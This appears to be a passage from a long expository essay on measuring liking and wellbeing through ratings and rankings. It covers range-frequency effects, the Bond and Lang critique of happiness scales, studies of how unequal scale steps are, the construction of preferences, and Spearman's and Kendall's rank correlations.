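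Suppose a guest's liking for a certain restaurant is 40, and it appears in two different lists of five:

| | Mostly poor restaurants | Mostly good restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Likings | 0, 10, 20, **40**, 100 | 0, **40**, 80, 90, 100 |
| Position in the range, *R* | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Position in the ranking, *F* | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Judgment, *J*, with *w* = 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.325 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 6.2, so a 6 | 3.9, so a 4 |

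The restaurant drops two grades although both lists have the same best and worst restaurants. The range also affects the grade. If the best restaurant in the mostly poor list had a liking of 50 instead of 100, *R* would be 0.8 and the restaurant being rated would get an 8.

The formula also implies that the steps between ratings are unequal, because ratings spread out where the items are crowded together. In the mostly poor list, the restaurants with likings of 10 and 20 get ratings of about 2.6 and 4.2, so ten units of liking add about 1.6 points. Between likings of 40 and 100, ten units add only about 0.6 points.

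Brown and Daniel saw this kind of shift when two groups rated the beauty of the same landscapes after first rating different ones. The groups' ratings differed considerably for the first few shared scenes but converged as they saw more of them. Brown and Daniel assume that such shifts mostly affect people's standards, not their impressions. Parducci applied his theory to happiness itself, arguing that how pleasant an experience is depends on its place among the others a person has in mind. On that view, the guest enjoys the restaurant less when the others on the list are better, so correcting her rating would be a mistake.

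### Bond and Lang's argument

Researchers have tested the assumption of equal steps most thoroughly with happiness and life satisfaction. Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and economists compare the average answers of different groups. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that such answers almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average.

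Suppose everyone answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy", and uses the same two cut-off points between the answers. We then know which of three intervals each person's happiness falls into, but not where in the interval it is. Group A is certain to have the higher average only if three conditions hold:

- Nobody in A gives the lowest answer.
- Nobody in B gives the highest answer.
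- The share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one.

Suppose 60 per cent of group A are very happy and 40 per cent pretty happy, while half of group B are pretty happy and half not too happy. If we line up each group from happiest to least happy, A is ahead at every point, however happiness varies among people who give the same answer, so A's average is higher. But in any large survey, some people in each group give each answer. If even a few people in B are very happy, they might be so much happier than everyone else that they raise B's average above A's.

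To get further, economists usually assume that happiness follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, in each group. The answers then yield a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for each group. But if happiness is only ordinal, we can just as well replace each person's happiness *h* with e^(*ch*), where *c* is a positive constant, as Bond and Lang do. This stretches the differences between happy people and makes the distribution log-normal, with a long tail to the right, like the distribution of incomes. Each group's mean becomes

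exp(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2).

The new mean depends on the spread as well as the old mean, so a group with a lower mean but a larger spread can overtake the other. This happens when *c* exceeds

2(*μ*A − *μ*B)/(*σ*B² − *σ*A²).

If group A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.4, the threshold for *c* is 0.4/0.4 = 1. At *c* = 0.5, the transformed means are about 1.87 for A and 1.78 for B, but at *c* = 2 they are about 55 for A and 81 for B. If the group with the lower mean has the smaller spread, the transformation −e^(−*ch*), which stretches the differences between unhappy people instead, can reverse the ranking. Neither transformation can reverse it only if the two spreads are exactly equal.

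In the article's empirical appendix, published in 2018 under the same title, Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings. One was the Easterlin paradox, in which richer people in a country tend to be happier, but average happiness doesn't rise as the country gets richer. Assuming normal distributions, average happiness in American surveys from 1973 to 2006 was slightly lower when national income was higher. But happiness also varied less between people in the years when income was higher. Stretching the differences at the unhappy end made the relation positive once *c* passed about 0.68, though it became statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only at 2.25.

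The argument is valid, and it also explains why relabelling the top grade reversed the order of two restaurants' mean grades. It doesn't affect medians in the same way, because an increasing function can't change which of two groups has the higher median happiness. How much it matters for means depends on which transformations are believable. Bond and Lang compare theirs with the distributions of American income and wealth, and consider a log-normal distribution of happiness no less plausible than a normal one. But the distribution of incomes is weak evidence about the distribution of happiness, and evidence about how people use the scale would be better.

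### Predicting what people do next

Ratings can be tested against what people do after giving them. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years, with about 700,000 observations. They compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the next.

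In nine of twelve comparisons, the single rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables, including income, education and marital status. The margins were mostly small. For job changes in Britain, the rating explained 4.4 per cent of the variation and the other variables 2.0 per cent, but for moving house in Australia the other variables explained more, 22.0 per cent against 19.5. The chance of leaving fell as satisfaction rose, in a nearly straight line, and allowing for the curvature improved the predictions very little. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people seem to sense a reliable numerical scale within themselves and can communicate it.

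Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, call this conclusion unwarranted, because a number can predict something without measuring it. The number of Beach Boys records people have bought would probably predict arthritis, since older people have bought more of them, but it doesn't measure health. This comparison is a little unfair to Kaiser and Oswald, who also compared each person's ratings across years and allowed for changes in income and family. Their results make it hard to believe that the ratings are arbitrary.

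However, the straight line doesn't show that the steps are equal. It would show this only if the chance of quitting also fell in a straight line as satisfaction itself rose, which nobody has established. If ratings rose with the square root of satisfaction, and the chance of quitting fell with the same square root, the graph would be straight even though the steps were unequal.

Pedersen and colleagues also object to a claim that people who received $10,000 gained three times more happiness in lower-income countries than in higher-income ones. They say the claim presumes a ratio scale, and that there is no evidence for one. But a gain is a difference between two levels of happiness, so the claim needs only an interval scale that people in both groups of countries use in the same way.

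### How unequal the steps would have to be

Another reply is to accept that some relabelling can reverse many results, and ask how strong it has to be. This treats being cardinal as a matter of degree, as do the limits on step sizes discussed earlier, and as *A Happy Probability* (2024) recommends. To measure this strength, Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, updated June 2026) defines the non-linearity *C* of a set of labels. *C* is the standard deviation of the steps between labels, divided by the largest standard deviation they could have. It is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale.

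In the earlier example, restaurant X had grades of 1, 5 and 5, restaurant Y had three 4s, and X overtook Y when the top grade was worth more than 5.5 instead of 5. At 5.5, the steps between grades are 1, 1, 1 and 1.5, and *C* is about 0.11. Restaurant Z, with grades of 1, 4 and 5, overtakes Y only when the top grade is worth more than 7, and at 7 *C* is about 0.33.

To find out which values of *C* are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States in April 2026. After rating their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, respondents saw a line with a slider for each number. They moved the sliders so that the distances between them matched how they had understood the scale when answering. The two ends stayed fixed, and the other sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer.

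Among the 883 people who passed checks on attention and comprehension, the average *C* was 0.174, after corrections for people who hadn't bothered to move the sliders all the way and for those who said they had meant the steps to be equal. About 36 per cent said that they had wanted perfectly equal steps, and very few people had a *C* above 0.5. Three other methods gave broadly similar results:

- **Instructions:** telling a random half of people to treat the steps as equal, and comparing their answers with the others', gave 0.119.
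- **Separate steps:** asking people to judge the size of each step one at a time gave 0.124.
- **Height and weight:** asking people to rate how tall or heavy they were from 0 to 10, and then asking for their actual measurements, gave about 0.14 for height and 0.17 to 0.24 for weight.

Height has a true value to check ratings against, but people may use the scale differently for height and for happiness. The slider result is weaker evidence for equal steps than it seems, because sliders left in their random starting positions would have an average *C* of only about 0.3, which puts 0.174 more than halfway from equal steps to random ones. But different people's steps were unequal in different places, so much of the unevenness should cancel out in the average of a large group.

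Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with 28,522 estimates of how factors such as income or marriage relate to it. If any relabelling is allowed, as it is on an ordinal scale, about 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign. If *C* can be no more than 0.15 to 0.20, about 25 per cent can. The papers' conclusions rest on only some of the estimates. Within the same limit, almost none of these that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level can change sign, but about 85 per cent of those with a *p*-value between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose their significance.

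Comparisons of size were much more sensitive to unequal steps. In a sample of 1.2 million Americans, assuming equal steps led to an estimate that someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. With a *C* of 0.2, the estimate could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Even slightly unequal steps can change how much better one thing appears than another, although they rarely change which appears better.

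Relabelling can also reverse estimates based on ratings of things other than happiness. In 16 papers that used such ratings, all from the leading economics journals, some relabelling could reverse 44 per cent of estimates about political preferences, 56 per cent about attitudes to risk and 58 per cent about trust. The figure for wellbeing in the same journals was 41 per cent.

This evidence weakens Bond and Lang's conclusion but doesn't fully answer it. Relabelling the categories gives everyone with the same rating the same value, whereas Bond and Lang's argument also relies on differences between people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur consider these differences a minor problem, because a continuous measure of life satisfaction gave them nearly the same estimates as separate categories did. That is reasonable for an 11-point scale, but a scale with three answers leaves far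 more room for differences within each answer.

### Whether there is a quantity to measure

All these tests assume that differences in satisfaction have sizes, which the ratings can match. *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2024) examines the objection that satisfaction is merely ordinal, meaning that its levels can be ranked but the differences between them have no sizes. This objection differs from doubting the rating procedure. Someone who suspects that ratings follow the logarithm of happiness still treats happiness as a quantity, since only a quantity has a logarithm.

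In an early version of the objection, the nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes von Kries couldn't make sense of the idea that one pain could be exactly ten times as strong as another. A long rod consists of shorter lengths of the same kind, but he thought successive increases in a sensation differ in quality and so can't be equal. His contemporary Jules Tannery gave the example of holding an object that gets hotter until the warmth turns into pain. Joel Michell defends a modern version of this argument.

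Optimists most often reply by citing the history of temperature. People could order things by warmth long before they could measure temperature, and establishing an approximately quantitative scale took centuries of building better instruments and linking temperature to other quantities. Michell answers that this success doesn't show that everything that comes in degrees is a quantity. Larroulet Philippi concludes that the objection gives optimists no good reason to give up, because Michell's argument describes the attribute in a way they need not accept, but he thinks they still have a lot to prove.

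That verdict seems right, and it limits what the slider experiment can show. Distances between positions on a line always add up, so the task can't identify people whose judgments of satisfaction don't add up. A person could space the sliders evenly just because the numbers 0 to 10 are evenly spaced. In a more demanding test, the person would also compare longer steps, such as 2 to 5 with 5 to 9, and the experimenter would check whether the answers satisfy the condition on adding steps. Birnbaum's experiments on differences are closer to this test than any survey of life satisfaction.

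### What can be corrected

Even if liking is a quantity, ratings can misrepresent it in three ways. Equal steps on one person's scale may not reflect equal differences in liking, different people may use the same number for different degrees of liking, and the same person's standards may shift with the context. People discussing whether "a 7 is really a 7" often confuse these problems, which need different corrections.

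**Unequal steps** are the hardest to correct, because nobody can observe a person's standards directly. Averaging helps if people's steps are unequal in different places. In simulations by Brown and Daniel, the average ratings of about 15 to 30 people were close to an interval scale even though individuals' steps were uneven. Averaging fails if most people distort the scale in the same way, for instance by squeezing too much into the top grade. Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend reporting how unequal the steps would have to be to overturn the result. This doesn't correct the ratings, but it helps readers judge how far to trust a conclusion.

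**Different standards** are easier to deal with if each person rates several things. Brown and Daniel give an example of two people who see three scenes exactly alike but rate them 4, 7 and 10 and 2, 4 and 6. The first person's ratings are always 1 plus 1.5 times the second's. To standardise the ratings, we subtract each person's mean and divide by her standard deviation:

*z* = (rating − her mean rating)/(standard deviation of her ratings)

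Both people's ratings then become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This only shifts and rescales the numbers, so any inequality between a person's steps stays the same.

Standardising assumes that the differences in mean and spread come from people's standards, not their feelings. Suppose one guest rates three restaurants 6, 7 and 8 because she likes them almost equally, and another rates them 1, 5 and 9 because he loves one and hates another. Their standardised ratings are identical, so his stronger preferences count no more than hers. Standardising also assumes that people have rated the same things, or comparable samples of them. If one critic visits only excellent restaurants and another only bad ones, standardising gives both sets of ratings an average of zero.

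Most surveys of happiness can't use this correction, because each person gives a single rating. Bond and Lang point out that with only three possible answers, the data can't show whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy. When surveys offered at least four answers, Bond and Lang could assume that happiness followed a normal or log-normal distribution and test whether different groups used the same cut-off points. They rejected shared cut-off points every time. Surveys that follow people over time offer a partial remedy. Kaiser and Oswald compared each person's ratings with that person's average over the years, which removed any constant difference in how generously people rate. This works only if each person's standards stay the same from year to year.

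Researchers can reduce **shifts with context** by having everyone rate the same items in different random orders. If there are too many items for one session, Brown and Daniel suggest including some common items in every session and using them to align the ratings. This assumes that groups rate the common items differently only because their standards differ, so researchers should draw the groups at random from the same population and randomly assign the other items to sessions.

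But adding a constant to one group's ratings may not be enough. The best and worst restaurants got the same ratings in both lists, while the rating of the one in between changed by more than two points. If we know the full list and the weight *w*, we can undo this by solving Parducci's formula for *R*. For the mostly poor list that gives (0.575 − 0.5 × 0.75)/0.5 = 0.4, and for the mostly good list (0.325 − 0.5 × 0.25)/0.5 = 0.4, so the restaurant has the same position in both. When someone rates her life as a whole, a researcher doesn't know which other lives, or which years of her own, she is comparing it with, and so has no list to put into the formula.

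## How people produce a ranking

Someone who ranks ten restaurants could compare all 45 pairs, but few people do. How much we can learn about their preferences from the ranking depends on the method they use instead.

### Ten Star Wars films

In *Preference synthesis illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong describes how he ranked the main Star Wars films. He studies how an AI system might learn people's preferences, and he used himself as the example.

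He made some judgments immediately. He was sure that *The Empire Strikes Back* was good and *The Phantom Menace* was terrible. If he ranked them first and last, those two placements settled 17 of the 45 pairs. He also found *A New Hope* and *The Force Awakens* easy to compare, because he considered them essentially the same film.

He needed arguments to rank the other films. He compared them on criteria that seemed relevant, generally the first or second that came to mind. He compared *Return of the Jedi* and *The Rise of Skywalker* on iconic characters and emotional arcs. *Rogue One* could have gone in many places in the ranking, lower if he had stressed emotional arcs and higher if he had stressed an exciting story.

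Comparing different pairs on different criteria can produce cycles, as it did with the three flats. Armstrong also found circular preferences, which he removed by comparing some of the films again. If he preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the final order could be ABC, BCA or CAB, depending on which judgment he gave up. A finished ranking therefore isn't evidence that someone's preferences were transitive, because the person may have discarded conflicting judgments.

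The table shows his order and the sign he put between each film and the next. The two columns of scores, which are not his, show what the signs do and don't determine.

| Film | Sign before the next film | First scores | Second scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Empire Strikes Back* | > | 25 | 28 |
| *Return of the Jedi* | ≥ | 23 | 27 |
| *The Last Jedi* | > | 22 | 27 |
| *Rogue One* | > | 20 | 26 |
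| *A New Hope* | = | 18 | 25 |
| *The Rise of Skywalker* | > | 18 | 25 |
| *The Force Awakens* | > | 16 | 24 |
| *Revenge of the Sith* | >> | 14 | 23 |
| *Attack of the Clones* | >>>>> | 10 | 20 |
| *The Phantom Menace* | | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong doesn't define the repeated signs, but they presumably stand for larger gaps. If so, his notation isn't purely ordinal, because a relabelling that keeps the same order could make the last gap the smallest, which would contradict the five signs.

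His notation falls between an ordinal and an interval scale, as the comparisons of the four desserts did. It isn't an interval scale because both sets of scores keep his order and give larger gaps to the steps with more signs, yet they differ in which film is closer to *Attack of the Clones*. Its distance from *The Phantom Menace* is 10 points in the first set and 20 in the second, while its distance from *The Empire Strikes Back* is 15 points in the first and 8 in the second.

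The equals sign is also ambiguous. Armstrong used it and "≥" mainly for pairs he couldn't compare well after placing both films relative to the rest. He tied *A New Hope* and *The Rise of Skywalker*, and giving them the same score means assuming that he found them equally good. He may even have preferred *The Rise of Skywalker*. He says he really liked it but didn't feel able to justify putting it above *A New Hope*, and he knew he was going to publish the list.

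The order also doesn't show that Armstrong thought *Revenge of the Sith* was a decent film. He wanted to place it higher, but it lost every direct comparison with the films outside its trilogy.

### Whether the order existed beforehand

Armstrong concludes that his ranking did not exist until he built it, and that he would have built a substantially different one in a different mood. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed a similar theory, according to Hayden and Niv (2021) in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They suggested that people construct their preferences when asked for them, which would explain why people's choices can conflict with the prices they give.

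His account is good evidence that he had no complete list to consult, but he is one person and he did the exercise only once. He may also have had a fixed but vague liking for each film, even though he remembers building the order. If he liked the middle films almost equally, small errors would reorder them from day to day and leave the best and worst in place, as he expects. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could ask some people to think about the characters first and others to think about the story. If people construct their order from whatever criterion comes to mind, the first group should rank films with strong characters higher than the second group does. Random errors around fixed likings wouldn't produce that difference.

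Even by Armstrong's own account, he had parts of the ranking before he worked out the rest. He expected his verdicts on the best and worst films to survive a change of mood, so what he had beforehand resembles a partial order. Once he had completed the ranking, he could use it to place a film he had left out. When a reader asked about *Solo*, he put it just below *Revenge of the Sith*.

### Feelings and ranks

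Armstrong mixed his feelings about the films with arguments he could defend. Pham, Faraji-Rad and colleagues (2015), in *Affect as an ordinal system of utility assessment*, propose that these two ways of judging tend towards different scale types. People mainly put things in order when they judge by their feelings (affective evaluation), but come closer to giving each thing a value of its own when they reason about its merits (cognitive evaluation). Pham and colleagues suggest that feelings evolved to guide choices such as whether to fight or flee, for which an animal needs to know only which option is better. They admit they have no direct evidence for this history, but they tested the difference between the two kinds of evaluation in six studies.

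In Study 1, 539 online workers saw six pictures and imagined ranking them on one quality and rating them on another. The first quality in each pair below is the more affective one.

| Pictures | Qualities | Would rank on the first, rate on the second | Would do the reverse | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | attractiveness, intelligence | 59.6% | 28.3% | 12.2% |
| Dishes | tastiness, ease of preparation | 56.0% | 39.7% | 4.3% |
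| Products | coolness, usefulness | 55.2% | 39.5% | 5.4% |

Participants had to assign one method to each quality, so anyone who would rather have rated everything had no way to say that. The participants also didn't do either task.

In Study 2, 92 online workers both ranked and rated six faces, with half the workers judging attractiveness and half judging intelligence. They then said which method fitted better. Ranking was the choice of 59.5 per cent of those judging attractiveness, but only 36.4 per cent of those judging intelligence. In a follow-up, 155 people were told to rely on either feelings or logic as they guessed how popular the people in some photographs were. Ranking seemed the better fit to 46.1 per cent of the feelings group and 26.5 per cent of the logic group.

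In Study 3, 99 students in a laboratory judged how appetising six pastries looked in pictures. Hidden scented candles filled one of two otherwise identical rooms with the smell of fresh pastries, which Pham and colleagues expected to engage people's feelings. Students who ranked the pastries were more confident in their answers with the scent (an average of 5.75 out of 7) than without it (4.97). Among students who rated the pastries, confidence did not differ significantly (5.07 with the scent and 5.32 without). In a follow-up with 216 people, colour photographs of bread raised confidence in rankings, but not in ratings, compared with black-and-white ones.

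These three studies concern how suitable a method feels. Study 4 looked for signs that people rank when nobody has asked them to. A group of 138 students, of whom the analysis kept 130, saw 12 photographs on one screen and rated each person from 0 to 100 with a slider. Some rated how excited they would be to go for a drink with the person, and others how effective it would be to work with them on a class assignment. Three results pointed to more comparing among those rating dates:

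- **Order of entry:** they followed the layout of the screen less closely. The correlation between the order of their answers and the order on the screen was 0.58, against 0.76 for teammates, where 1 means identical orders and 0 no relation. They were also slightly more likely to start with the people they rated highest (0.14 against −0.05).
- **Location:** they remembered better where their three favourites had appeared.
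- **Recall of ranks:** shown their second, third and fourth choices again, they put 2.03 of the three in the right place on average, against 1.62 for teammates.

The two groups took about the same time and recognised the faces equally well, so differences in attention probably don't explain the results. But a correlation of 0.14 is weak evidence that people mentally ranked all 12 people, because someone could produce it by picking out one or two attractive faces first. Pham and colleagues call the difference in recall significant at the 5 per cent level, but their test statistic of 3.79 is just below the usual threshold of 3.84 for comparing two groups.

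The last two studies tested whether ranking could explain two known features of affective judgments, scope insensitivity (responding little to how much of something there is) and reference dependence (judging an outcome by comparing it with others). Online workers first judged pictures of people, dishes and gadgets on either affective or cognitive qualities. Some ranked the pictures, some rated them, and a control group judged them only in their heads.

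The 815 people in Study 5 named the most they would pay for a friend's bundle of 5 or 10 DVDs. The 1,309 people in Study 6 imagined winning $25 on a coin toss that could have paid $15 or $50 instead, and rated their excitement from 1 to 7.

| First task | Price for 5 DVDs | Price for 10 DVDs | Excitement, other prize $15 | Excitement, other prize $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, affective | $24.16 | $37.45 | 6.68 | 4.84 |
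| Control, cognitive | $24.91 | $58.79 | 6.32 | 5.15 |
| Ranking, affective | $26.66 | $38.56 | 6.61 | 4.81 |
| Ranking, cognitive | $28.21 | $43.35 | 6.43 | 4.74 |
| Rating, affective | $23.82 | $44.30 | 6.46 | 5.19 |
| Rating, cognitive | $23.72 | $46.10 | 6.45 | 5.11 |

In the control group, people who had judged affective qualities offered 55 per cent more for twice as many DVDs, while those who had judged cognitive qualities offered 136 per cent more. After ranking, the increases were 45 per cent for affective qualities and 54 per cent for cognitive ones. After rating, they were 86 and 94 per cent. The method people had just used mattered more than which qualities they had judged. Similarly, knowing that the other prize was $50 instead of $15 lowered excitement more after ranking than after rating, whichever qualities people had judged.

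Pham and colleagues conclude that feelings produce both effects partly by making people think in ranks. The data fit that conclusion, but neither study shows whether people respond to rank or to the size of the difference. Someone who feels the exact difference between $25 and the other prize would also be less excited about the $25 when the other prize was $50. A sharper test would compare other prizes of $50 and $500. If only rank matters, the $25 should be equally disappointing in both cases.

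The effects are also modest. The argument of Studies 5 and 6 rests on three-way interactions that account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. All six studies were hypothetical. Two used students and the other four used online workers. Pham and colleagues also mention a field study at a speed-dating event, where judgments of attractiveness were again more ordinal than judgments of intelligence. No independent replication seems to have been published.

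The nearest outside evidence comes from a different task, labelling emotions in videos. *Grounding truth via ordinal annotation* (2015) reports that people agreed more with one another when they used a rank-based tool than a rating tool. This is a practical advantage for ranking, but agreement may be higher simply because ranks don't depend on how generously each person rates.

Pham and colleagues claim only that affective judgments are more ordinal than cognitive ones. Their results don't imply that feelings have no strength or that reasoning gives people an interval scale.

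### Value as a rank among memories

Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, go further and assume that people have no stable internal scales of value. When someone considers a sum of money, other sums come to mind, partly from the options in front of her and partly from memory. She judges only whether her sum is larger or smaller than each of them, and counts how many are smaller. The sum's value to her is its position in the ranking, (rank − 1)/(*n* − 1), as in Parducci's formula, except that the ranking also includes the sums she remembers. Stewart and colleagues chose ordinal comparisons because people are good at telling two stimuli apart but bad at judging the magnitude of either.

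Suppose one woman has mostly small sums in mind (£0, £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500), while another has evenly spaced ones (£0, £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500).

| Sum | Value among mostly small sums | Value among evenly spread sums |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 |
| £100 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| £200 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| £500 | 1 | 1 |

Each woman now chooses between £200 for certain and an even chance of £500 or nothing. If they weigh values by their probabilities, the gamble is worth 0.5 to both. The first woman takes the £200, which is worth 0.83 to her, and the second takes the gamble. They choose differently only because of what they remember, although they seem to differ in their attitude to risk.

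*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) describes an experiment in which people chose between gambles with prizes from one or the other of these two sets of sums. As predicted, those who saw the mostly small prizes chose as if the value of money levelled off more sharply.

In another experiment, shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55 per cent chance of 50p and a 15 per cent chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between 50p and £1.50, the more likely they were to choose the gamble with the larger prize. Those prices had nothing to do with the gambles, but according to this theory, each one the shopper remembered increased the difference in rank between the two prizes.

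The theory also offers a reason why extra money matters less to people as sums get larger. Stewart and colleagues used a year of credits to accounts at a British bank as a stand-in for the gains people remember. Small credits were much more common than large ones, so as a sum grows, each additional pound moves it above fewer remembered gains, and the theory gives £1,000 less than twice the value of £500. For probabilities, they counted how often English speakers use phrases such as "highly unlikely". The resulting curve had a parameter of 0.59, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated from choices in 1992.

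If Stewart and colleagues are right, someone can sense distances between options without having a scale of value. The difference in value between two options grows with the number of remembered items that lie between them, as with the phones scored by Borda's method. Armstrong's five signs might then mean that he could think of many films worse than *Attack of the Clones* but better than *The Phantom Menace*. These distances would change whenever different examples came to mind, so they wouldn't form a lasting interval scale of his preferences.

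The theory is hard to test because nobody can see what a person has in mind. A researcher with enough freedom to guess at the person's memories could explain almost any choice, which is why the supermarket receipts are valuable. Stewart and colleagues drop the range term from Parducci's formula, and argue that remembered items from outside the list could produce what looks like a range effect. *Context dependency in risky decision making* reports context effects that both theories explain.

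Experiments in which people learn the rewards of options by trial and error give some support to the idea that people value options by rank. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* reports that a range rule, based on the highest and lowest values in a set, fit the data better than the main alternative but was inaccurate for the middle options. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, a rank-based model accounted for how a poor third option changed people's estimates of two better ones, while the range rule did not.

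Noguchi and Stewart relax the assumption that comparisons are purely ordinal. In their version, a value 10 per cent higher than another wins a comparison half the time, and one 20 per cent higher wins almost always. Every win still counts as one point, but the chance of winning depends on the size of the difference, which makes the model more realistic about small differences.

### Does value come before comparison?

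Many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, think the steps happen in the opposite order, with the brain first giving each option a value on a common scale and then comparing the values. If so, a person ranking ten films would only have to sort ten numbers.

Their main evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises experiments in which monkeys chose between juices, and the experimenters inferred the juices' relative values from those choices. If a monkey takes one drop of apple juice as readily as three drops of grape juice, apple juice is worth three times as much per drop. The activity of some cells varied with the value of one juice on offer, that of others with which juice the monkey chose, and that of others with the value of the chosen juice. Electrically stimulating the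 region could bias or disrupt choices. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that in people, activity in overlapping regions varies with the value of things as different as money, smells and attractive faces.

Hayden and Niv doubt that these signals are values, which they define as cardinal amounts of worth that an option has regardless of what it is compared with. Someone can know that she prefers an orange to an apple without being able to put a value on either. Activity that rises with value might also reflect attention, a planned movement or the preference itself. Hayden and Niv suggest that people and animals instead learn directly which action to take.

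Hayden and Niv also point to rules that produce choices without assigning values to the options. A person using the priority heuristic compares options on one feature and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. According to Hayden and Niv, this explains the Allais choices and several kinds of cycle. Choice therefore doesn't require values, although the brain may still compute them.

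Experiments that interfere with the brain should be more decisive than correlations, but their results conflict. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, while damaging or inactivating it has had inconsistent effects. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports one negative result. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task, which helps in predicting outcomes. But value signals also occur elsewhere in the brain, so an animal that can choose without this region may still be using values.

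Context effects don't show whether people compute values or only compare options, either. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* notes that people's valuations and the related brain activity shift with the range of other options. Comparison theories predict such shifts, but a brain that computes values might produce them too, because nerve cells have a limited range of firing rates and can distinguish the current options better by adjusting to their range. Comparison theories also needn't be ordinal, since many still assume that people compare values on an interval scale, as *Local Choices* points out.

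Even if a cell reliably fired faster for better options, its firing rate would show only their order. To conclude that equal increases in firing stand for equal steps in liking, a researcher needs a scale of liking to compare the firing with. In the juice experiments, that scale comes from the monkey's choices and the number of drops, but films have no such quantity to vary.

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to, and argue only that it doesn't usually choose this way. That seems the most plausible position on current evidence. It would also help explain why people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. People have to produce a number when asked for a price, but they may not have used one when choosing.

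## What a rank correlation computes

A rank correlation is a single number that measures how far two rankings agree, such as a guest's and a critic's rankings of the same five restaurants. The calculation starts from the finished rankings, so the result is the same whether the guest compared all ten pairs of restaurants or wrote down the first order that came to mind.

The most common rank correlations are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. Both are 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For *n* options without ties, rho is

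*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the number of places between an option's positions in the two rankings. Tau depends on pairs instead. If the rankings put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders,

*τ* = (*C* − *D*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Suppose the critic's order is ABCDE. The table compares it with the orders of four guests.

| Guest's order | Places moved by A, B, C, D, E | Σ*d*² | *ρ* | Reversed pairs | *τ* |
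|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCADE | 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.7 | A–B, A–C | 0.6 |
| BADCE | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.8 | A–B, C–D | 0.6 |
| BACDE | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.9 | A–B | 0.8 |
| ABCED | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | D–E | 0.8 |

BCADE and BADCE each reverse two of the ten pairs, so they have the same tau. In both orders, the restaurants also move a total of four places, a sum known as Spearman's footrule. Rho differs only because it squares the distances, so moving one restaurant two places counts as much as moving four restaurants one place each.

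Rho and tau can both be computed from the differences between pairs of options. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) prove in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that correlating two sets of scores gives the same result as correlating all the differences between pairs of scores. Rho is therefore the correlation between the two rankings' differences in rank. As the blog post *rankings versus ratings* (2015) points out, we can also keep only the sign of each difference, which shows which option is higher. Correlating these signs gives tau.

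### Was Stevens right about rank correlation?

Stevens put rank-order correlation in the interval row of his 1946 table because he thought it treated ranks as equally spaced. His 1959 table, reprinted in Wright's *S. S. Stevens Revisited* (1997), lists it under ordinal scales. The reprint gives no reason for the change.

The later table is right by Stevens's own test of invariance. Squaring a guest's grades of 9, 8, 5, 4 and 1 doesn't change the restaurants' ranks, so rho and tau stay the same.

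But the 1946 remark is right about how to interpret rho, which treats the ranks 1 to 5 as scores. Suppose the gap between third and fourth place is really twice as wide as the other gaps, so that better scores would be 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The ordinary correlation with the critic's scores is then about 0.83 for BCADE and 0.71 for BADCE. BADCE now has the lower correlation because it swaps C and D across the wide gap. We can therefore use rho to judge which guest's liking is closer to the critic's only if the places are equally spaced, and a ranking doesn't show whether they are.

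Tau avoids this problem because the spacing of the places doesn't affect which option in a pair is higher. "These rankings disagree about two pairs out of ten" is a purely ordinal statement. But tau counts every reversed pair equally. Someone who thinks reversing two very different restaurants is worse than reversing two similar ones needs a measure that includes the size of the difference, which must come from outside the ranking.

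### Mistakes at the top of the list

BACDE and ABCED have the same rho and the same tau with the critic's ranking, ABCDE. Someone who uses BACDE to choose a single restaurant will go to the critic's second choice, while the mistake in ABCED wouldn't affect her choice.

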